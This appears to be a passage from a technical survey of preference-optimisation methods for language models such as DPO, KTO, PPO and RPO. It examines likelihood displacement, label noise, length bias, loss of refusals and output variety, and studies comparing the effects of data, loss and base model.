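A likely cause is that the DPO loss falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, even if both answers become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Whether it is harmful depends on which answers gain the lost probability.

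Suppose a model can answer a question with Yes, No or Never, and the preference data rank No above Never. Suppose also that training can change only the weight the model gives to a word's emphasis, scored as 0 for Yes, 1 for No and 2 for Never. Lowering that weight by 2 multiplies No's probability by $e^{-2}$ and Never's by $e^{-4}$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Answer | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
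|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 60% | 43% | −0.32 |
| Never (rejected) | 30% | 3% | −2.32 |
| Yes | 10% | 54% | +1.68 |

The margin has grown from 0 to 2, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60. Training is going well by that measure, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues saw this happen in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 85% to 1%, and Yes was among the words that gained most. In other cases the displacement was harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 99% to 3%, but the words that gained were other spellings of it, such as a lower-case "yes". IPO, which also depends only on the margin, gave similar results.

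They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. Training on a model's own answers usually helps, but a model that already refuses most unsafe requests will often write two similar refusals.

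Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame DPO's problems on how it treats the rejected answer. If the chosen answer has a probability of 20% and the rejected one 5%, the loss is four times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the chosen answer's. But the loss is equally sensitive to the two *log*-probabilities, and in their simplified model DPO moves both answers' raw scores by the same amount. The imbalance therefore depends on the scale used to measure it, and similarity between the answers seems a better explanation for the lost refusals.

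### Remedies in the data and in the loss

Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the hidden vectors that the network computes at each token. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = h_w \cdot h_l - \lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

Training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores reduced the probability of the chosen answers most in the groups with the highest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop.

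For the refusal data, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Keeping all the pairs and adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised the rate by less. Changing the data therefore worked better than changing the loss, although it meant discarding 95% of the pairs.

A developer can also choose the loss separately for each pair. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that DPO did worse on UltraFeedback pairs whose two answers had similar ratings. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with a clear gap and plain SFT to the chosen answers in the other 7,387 pairs. It beat DPO on three chat benchmarks, so pairs that harm a model under one loss can help it under another. But some of the gain comes from training on the easiest pairs first, which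 also improved ordinary DPO.

Other remedies change the formula. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability collapses and adds a term to limit this. With this term, DPO leaves the chosen answers about as probable as before.

Displacement may sometimes be the right outcome, though. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a preference pair shows which answer is better but not whether either is good. It estimates that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen answers. If Llama's own answers are better than both answers in a pair, training should probably make both less likely.

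Anchored losses therefore control separately whether each answer's probability rises or falls. One of them, APO-Zero, pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, it scored lower than all four pairwise losses on chat benchmarks with Llama 8B, so preventing displacement doesn't guarantee better answers.

### When the model can't fit the preferences

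DPO can also fail with unlimited, correctly labelled data and perfect optimisation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with three answers whose true scores are 3, 2 and 1. The model has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the middle answer therefore always lowers the probability of the best one.

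The model starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three answers equally likely. Suppose almost all the data compare the middle answer with the worst, and people prefer the middle one 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$, where the model writes the middle answer 67% of the time and the best one only 9%. The average score falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move $\theta$ to about −1 and raise the average to 2.4.

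If most of the data compared the best answer with the middle one, DPO would also move in the right direction. So when a model is too limited to fit all the preferences, the result depends on which pairs people compared.

The proposed correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each answer's score so that the loss can account for preferences the model can't represent. A penalty discourages the offsets from absorbing anything the model could learn itself. Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback or on pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions.

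| Loss | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

Scores differ by 12 points between the losses when the training data don't resemble the test, and by 5 points when they do. Switching to the more relevant data adds between 13 and 20 points, depending on the loss. These results show that AuxDPO can help, but they don't show that the theory correctly explains why. The offsets could also help by absorbing wrong labels, for example.

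### Safety on unfamiliar prompts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared losses on LLaMA-7B, starting from a checkpoint with no safety training. The preference data mixed general instructions with safety examples. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, as judged by a larger Llama model. The first column uses prompts from the same source as the training data, and the other two use prompts from new sources.

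| Training | Familiar source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

On familiar prompts, the four preference methods are within 6 points of each other. On DataAdvisor they are up to 50 points apart, so a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would miss most of the difference. All the methods wrongly refused about 2% of harmless prompts or fewer, so DPO and PPO didn't get their results by refusing everything.

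Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO generalised poorly because of its SFT term. The same kind of term protected refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Both results would make sense if the term mainly keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, which would help a model that already refuses and hinder one that doesn't.

However, Janiak and colleagues tuned the methods unevenly, adjusting only PPO's KL penalty and using a $\beta$ of 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues found the opposite order when they trained OLMo-3-7B without a fine-tuning stage. After KTO training, 76.5% of responses to the violence prompts were safe, compared with 58.1% after DPO. So neither KTO nor DPO is reliably safer.

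The methods differed less in measured truthfulness. Janiak and colleagues found that all the methods were about equally accurate on familiar prompts, while DPO and KTO did better on new ones. Neither study tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Some apparent differences in generalisation also come from how well each method scores on the kind of data it was trained on. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. The methods scored about the same on news, where DPO won 58.1% of comparisons, GRPO 58.8% and PPO 59.7%. DPO's win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit to news and GRPO's by only 4. They take this as evidence that online training generalises better, but DPO's larger drop comes almost entirely from its much higher score on Reddit.

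How much of each answer the loss covers can matter as much as the loss formula. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) introduces POET, which cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one before applying DPO. This raised the share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1% on Mistral 7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% on Llama-3 8B. The paper's explanation is that a refusal usually differs from a harmful answer in its opening words.

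Pretraining had a smaller effect in one controlled test. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on general chat preferences lowered refusal rates by 9.1 points in a model whose pretraining ended with web text, and by 6.8 points in a matched model whose pretraining ended with safety text.

### Why DPO can make answers longer

DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so a small change at every token has a larger total effect on a long answer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping at each token, which gives an average length of 100 tokens. If training halves this chance, the average length doubles and the log-probability of continuing rises by 0.005 at each token. For a chosen answer of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, this increases the margin by about 0.5, so making the model's answers longer is enough to lower the DPO loss.

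Length normalisation, which divides each total by the answer's length, makes this incentive much weaker but doesn't remove it. The same change then widens the gap by only 0.0035. Even after multiplying by a typical SimPO $\beta$ of 2.5, the result is 0.009, compared with 0.05 for DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

The best-tuned models of Ahrabian and colleagues fit this account, since those trained with DPO gave answers about a fifth longer than those trained with LN-DPO, a loss that differs from DPO only in dividing by answer length.

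The data also affect the length of answers. Janiak and colleagues found that DPO and KTO often gave less concise answers than the SFT model, while PPO gave more concise ones. They suggest that adding safety examples kept PPO from being long-winded, as an earlier PPO model trained on the same kind of instruction data had been. Some of DPO's extra length was useful, since DPO was better at offering a safe alternative when it refused unfamiliar prompts.

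### Wrong labels

Several losses aim to limit the damage from wrong labels. IPO tries to do this by setting a finite target for the margin, but it also pushes hardest on the pairs furthest from that target. With $\beta = 0.1$, a wrongly labelled pair with a margin of −20 gets five times its initial push under IPO, compared with 1.8 times under DPO.

Two other variants assume that a known share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. With $m = \beta\rho_\theta$ and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, they are

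$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The first, conservative DPO, is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. If 20% of labels are wrong, the target is $m = 1.39$. The second, robust DPO, equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels when averaged over random errors. *MPO* (2025) also describes it as reducing the effect of noise "on average". Most pairs have only one label, though, so if the model can fit every pair separately, robust DPO keeps pushing each margin in the labelled direction without limit, even when the label is wrong.

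Im and Li find that resistance to noise depends heavily on the data. In their theory, a model can tolerate many wrong labels if the examples with opposite preferences form tight, well-separated clusters in its internal representation. When the clusters are less distinct, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels. Going from 10% to 40% wrong labels would require about 16 times as many pairs.

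Im and Li trained Llama models to agree or disagree with statements about particular behaviours, with up to half the labels flipped. Under all three losses tested (DPO, IPO and SLiC), accuracy fell less for the behaviour whose clusters were further apart. The starting model also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the most robust and Llama 3.2 3B the least. Im and Li did not test conservative or robust DPO, so we can't tell from this experiment whether those losses work as claimed.

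### Disagreement and variety

Conflicting labels can also reflect real differences in taste. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and 60% of people prefer one of them. At the optimum of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the model producing the majority's answer rather than the other are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which is 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO share this problem, and notes that it can make a model use one of two synonyms almost exclusively even when readers only slightly prefer it.

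With the same $\beta$, a model at IPO's optimum would give the majority's answer only 73% of the time. But DPO with $\beta = 0.4$ gives the same 73%, so on a single question like this, changing the coefficient can have the same effect as changing the loss.

The data can reduce the variety of a model's outputs even more than the loss does. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 summaries of each text and measured how much they differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 after SFT, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO. When a larger model wrote the chosen answers, the score fell to 0.07–0.08 for the offline losses, but was 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of the summaries from the models trained on those answers used a template beginning "The article discusses", copied from the larger model.

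Other results are mixed. Janiak and colleagues found little difference between methods on a combined measure of variety, although most preference methods reduced variety in meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some model families lose most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO. A developer can also select more varied answers for the preference pairs without changing the loss, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) does.

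### Feedback without pairs

Sometimes the available data limit which losses a developer can use. A chat service may have a million answers that users marked good or bad, but only one answer to each prompt. KTO can train on these records as they are, but DPO needs two answers to each prompt. The developer could have another model write the second answers and then use DPO, but this adds cost and changes the training data.

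*Safe at the Margins* (2025) considers this problem for Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, for which paired safety data may be unavailable. It reports that KTO's training was unstable and suggests that the reference point $z_0$, the estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model, may be the cause. It proposes a variant, KTO-S, that changes how $z_0$ enters the loss. Karouzos and colleagues made KTO's good and bad labels by splitting up ordinary preference pairs, so the higher safety score they found for KTO doesn't settle how well it handles unpaired data.

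## What do studies find that vary several factors in one pipeline?

Most of the comparisons so far changed only one factor, and each used its own models and benchmarks, so a 10-point effect of the data in one paper is hard to compare with a 2-point effect of the loss in another. A few research groups have changed both the data and the algorithm, starting from the same model and scoring every run on the same tests. Their results are more direct evidence on the question.

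Ivison and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind in 2024. They scored Tülu 2 13B on 11 benchmarks grouped into six categories (factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following) and averaged the category scores. The model scored 56.8 before they trained it with DPO on each of their 14 datasets. The last column below leaves safety out of the average.

| Preference data | Average | Without safety |
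|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 56.2 | 49.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| Nectar | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall ratings | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 61.0 | 54.8 |

Scores across the 14 datasets span 9.5 points, but much of that range comes from the two lowest-scoring datasets. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data, apparently because the site's volunteers often preferred more toxic answers. Without the safety category, the range shrinks to 5.5 points, and the 2023 Arena data moves from second-worst to fourth-best.

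### Testing the ranking of data over algorithm

Ivison and colleagues then trained with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scores higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms. In an analysis of variance on these ten scores, the data account for 96% of the variation, the algorithm for 3% and their interaction for 1%. Ivison and colleagues accordingly rank preference data first and the algorithm second, ahead of the reward model and the prompts used in PPO.

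That comparison sets many datasets against only two algorithms, so a fairer test uses the average gap between two randomly chosen datasets. Across the 14 datasets, that gap is 2.5 points, or 1.7 without safety. PPO's lead over DPO is 0.7 points, or about 0.35 without safety. So the data still matters several times as much as the algorithm for a developer who picks a dataset at random.

The choice of data matters much less to someone who already uses UltraFeedback. Changing only how its ratings were combined moved the average score by 0.7 points, the same as switching from DPO to PPO. Both effects are close to the noise, since the same PPO setup scored 62.2 in one experiment and 61.7 when Ivison and colleagues reported it in a later one. PPO's lead is statistically significant across the five datasets (p is about 0.04 for the averages above), but each score comes from a single training run.

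Larger differences between PPO and DPO on individual skills also cancel out in the averages. On Nectar, PPO was 5.4 points better than DPO at reasoning and 6.6 better at coding, but 8.0 worse at truthfulness. On UltraFeedback, PPO was 2.2 points better at truthfulness. A developer who cared mainly about truthful answers would therefore want to choose the algorithm and the dataset together.

Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises it as "Data Quality Dominates" and cites an 8% improvement from better data. Ivison and colleagues measured that 8% against the starting model, for instruction following and truthfulness, so it includes the gain from preference training itself as well as any gain from using better preference data.

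### Reward models, prompts and a second base model

PPO also involves choices about the reward model that DPO doesn't. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the GSM8K score by 5 points but the overall average by only 0.6. Training the smaller reward model on about four times as many comparisons, from six datasets, raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the language model trained with it got slightly worse overall.

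The prompts mattered when they matched the test. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, GSM8K accuracy rose from the starting model's 46% to 62%. However, adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mixture lowered the overall average with all four reward models.

Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the study on Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the same SFT data as Tülu 2.

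| Training | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| PPO, small reward model | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 62.4 | 58.9 |

(The text of the paper says that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but its own table shows the opposite.)

Moving to the newer base model adds 3.1 points under DPO, about three times the gain from moving from DPO to PPO (about 1 point) and slightly more than the average gap between two datasets (2.5). The 3.1 is a rough estimate because the study has only two base models. Such averages can also hide differences between base models, as the last row shows. The mixed prompts lowered the score by 0.4 points on Llama 2 and by 6.9 on Llama 3, where the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The Llama 3 result may have been a failed run. If it was real, the effect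 of the prompts depended on the base model more than any other effect in the study did.

### Losses and data in the Tülu 3 recipe

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes the next large recipe from the same institute, the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers first compared losses on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7.

| Loss | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
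|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

The best versions of the four losses differ by up to 4.4 points, while length-normalised DPO alone varies by 10.5 points depending on its settings. Length-normalised DPO was the only loss that improved on the starting model, and the developers adopted it. But it also had the largest search over settings, and its best run made one pass over the data, while the DPO run made three. With everything else fixed, cutting the passes from three to one raised its score by 3.9 points. With three passes and the same learning rate as DPO, its best score was 55.7, half a point above DPO's. Much of its advantage may therefore come from shorter training.

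With that loss fixed, the developers tried different data mixtures. Thirteen of these scored between 60.8 and 62.3, a narrower range than the losses produced, though all thirteen were variations on a dataset that already worked well. The choice of judge mattered little. Five language models, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the models trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3.

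Adding unique prompts improved performance, as did including answers from the starting model. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining existing answers to the same prompts gave no improvement on average. The final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 on the 70-billion-parameter one. The gain may have been greater on the larger model because it was stronger than the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers. If so, a dataset's value depends on the model being trained on it.

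The clearest interaction is between the data and the learning rate. These are average scores for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Learning rate | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | 71.2 | 74.4 |

Mixture 1 is better by 1.6 points at the higher learning rate, but mixture 2 is better by 3.2 points at the lower one. Most dataset comparisons fix the learning rate first, and a team that did so here could have discarded the better data. The scores come from single runs, so a repeat might narrow these gaps.

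PPO had a small lead over DPO in the study by Ivison and colleagues. When the developers compared the two again for the next recipe, using the same prompts, PPO finished slightly behind, though they hadn't tuned its reward model. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so they kept DPO for the preference stage.

### A synthetic judge on a common scale

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, instead of people to label all the preference pairs and score the finished models. They did this because a benchmark may reward qualities that the preference labels don't reflect, which makes it hard to tell how well an algorithm learned from the labels.

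They organised the losses into a family called RPO. DPO learns only which answer is better, whereas RPO can also learn by how much. Its loss compares the model's scaled margin $\beta\rho_\theta$ with the gap between a reward model's scores $r^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = D\big[\,\beta\rho_\theta\,\big\|\,\eta\,\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ rescales the rewards and $D$ measures how far apart the two gaps are. $D$ can be half the squared difference, or it can be the KL divergence between the two gaps after $\sigma$ converts them into probabilities. In the example pair from earlier, $\beta\rho_\theta$ is 0.3. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one and $\eta = 1$, the squared version gives a loss of 1.45 and the KL version 0.22. As the target gap goes to infinity, the KL version becomes DPO, which gives a loss of 0.55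 on this pair.

Sun and colleagues trained fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B on 120,000 real user prompts, with answers sampled from the starting model, and tuned each method. The table shows how much the judge's average reward changed on new prompts from the same source. The last three rows use the KL version of RPO.

| Change | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| From SFT to DPO | +0.22 | +0.34 |
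| From the worst to the best offline pairwise setup | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| From two answers per prompt to four | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| From offline to online training | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| From the true judge to a learned reward model, online | −0.31 | −0.41 |

(The second row compares DPO, SimPO, KTO and both versions of RPO, each trained on two answers per prompt.)

Moving from the 8B model to the 70B one adds 0.30 under DPO. The choice of loss therefore matters between about a quarter and a half as much as a nearly ninefold increase in parameters, a larger share than Li's ranking would suggest. Most of the loss's effect comes from avoiding KTO and the squared version of RPO. On the 8B model, DPO, SimPO and the KL version of RPO are within 0.04 of each other.

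The quality of the reward made the largest difference. When Sun and colleagues replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, online training barely improved on SFT, with win rates against the SFT model of 57% for the 8B model and 53% for the 70B one. Offline DPO reached 71% and 82% from the same pairs. This conflicts with Swamy and colleagues' finding that online DPO with a learned reward model beat offline DPO by at least 10 points. Sun and colleagues did not try to find a good way to train the reward model, and they saw the true reward fall while the learned one kept rising. Their result shows how much online training can lose with a poor reward model, which may not be how much it usually loses.

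The effect of the loss also changed with the other factors. With four answers per prompt, the KL version beat the squared one on the 8B model by 10 points of win rate in offline training and by less than 1 in online training. On the 70B model, the pattern reversed, and the gap was 1 point offline and 7 online. The reversal could be due to chance, because the 70B figures come from single runs and the squared version's online training sometimes broke down. The experiments varied the kind of data in only one test, in which real prompts worked better than synthetic ones.

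### What recent open recipes chose

Developers of open models have mostly settled on one loss and worked on other parts of the pipeline. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, the developers tried different learning rates and dataset sizes. They followed the delta-learning idea to build the preference pairs, with Qwen3 32B writing each chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B each rejected one. More SFT on the chosen answers alone made the model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it.

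| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | DPO | Final | 32B: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 |

(LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. "Final" means after the first release's reinforcement learning.)

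DPO added about 2 points at both sizes, and the larger model's lead stayed at about 7.4 points. The gains on mathematics and code are far larger than the benchmarks' noise, which the developers measured by repeating each evaluation three times on 14 models. DPO lowered the IFEval score, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its level before DPO. The developers found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT, so the 2 points may understate what DPO contributed.

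Testing prompt mixtures on ordinary answers and then reusing the best mixtures with long reasoning traces saved money. This approach assumes that the best prompts are the same for both kinds of answer.

A recipe can fail on a different model even when the loss and preference pairs stay the same. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reused Olmo 3's pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Plain DPO left this model less accurate than it was after SFT, although the same recipe didn't harm a model with a conventional design. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly between subnetworks, because they had set these up for much higher learning rates. After they switched the mechanisms off, DPO improved the answers without damaging reasoning.

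*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses DPO throughout to test whether one pair of answer-writing models suits every learner. On Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, five pairs raised the average of seven benchmarks by 0.55 points, compared with 3.2 for the preference mixture designed for OLMo 2 1B. That mixture added 3.8 points on Gemma 2 2B. Pairing Qwen3 4B with 0.6B added 1.6 points on Gemma and 0.2 on Qwen2, while pairing Qwen3 32B with 0.6B added at most 0.3 on either. The same dataset was best for both learners, but the value of the second-best depended on the learner.

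Other developers, including those of Rufus-Air, have dropped the offline preference loss. Chang and colleagues compared Rufus-Air with two other models trained from the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. On AIME 2025, the three scored between 83.8% and 88.3%. On IFBench, a harder test of following precise instructions, Rufus-Air scored 76.9% and the others 33.6% and 29.3%. With the base model fixed, differences in later training had little effect on competition mathematics but a very large effect on instruction following. The three models differed in SFT data, rewards and algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

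### The missing experiment

No published study appears to cross several losses with several distinct preference datasets and several base models. Existing designs each leave out one factor. Li and Gorbatovski and colleagues crossed losses with models, and Djuhera and colleagues crossed datasets with models. The closest to a full crossing is probably *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), which trains Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO and SimPO on different subsets of the same data. It was designed to test a way of selecting preference pairs, and finds that training on a well-chosen third of the data can beat training on all of it. With only two losses and one data source, it can't show much about the relative effects of loss, data and base model.

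A study that tested every combination of loss, dataset and base model would be affordable. Four losses, four datasets and three base models make 48 combinations. Six tuning runs and three runs with new seeds for each would make 432 runs. Llama 3.1 8B needed 11 GPU-hours for one pass over TuluDPO. If every run took that long, the total would be about 4,750 GPU-hours, or $14,000 at Li's rate of $3 an hour, excluding evaluation. Ahrabian and colleagues used 18 times as much compute to compare three losses.

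The design would also make better use of its runs. Each loss would have 36 final runs spread across the datasets and models. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the difference between two losses' averages would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 1.3 for five seeds per loss. The same runs would show whether the best loss changes with the dataset or the base model.
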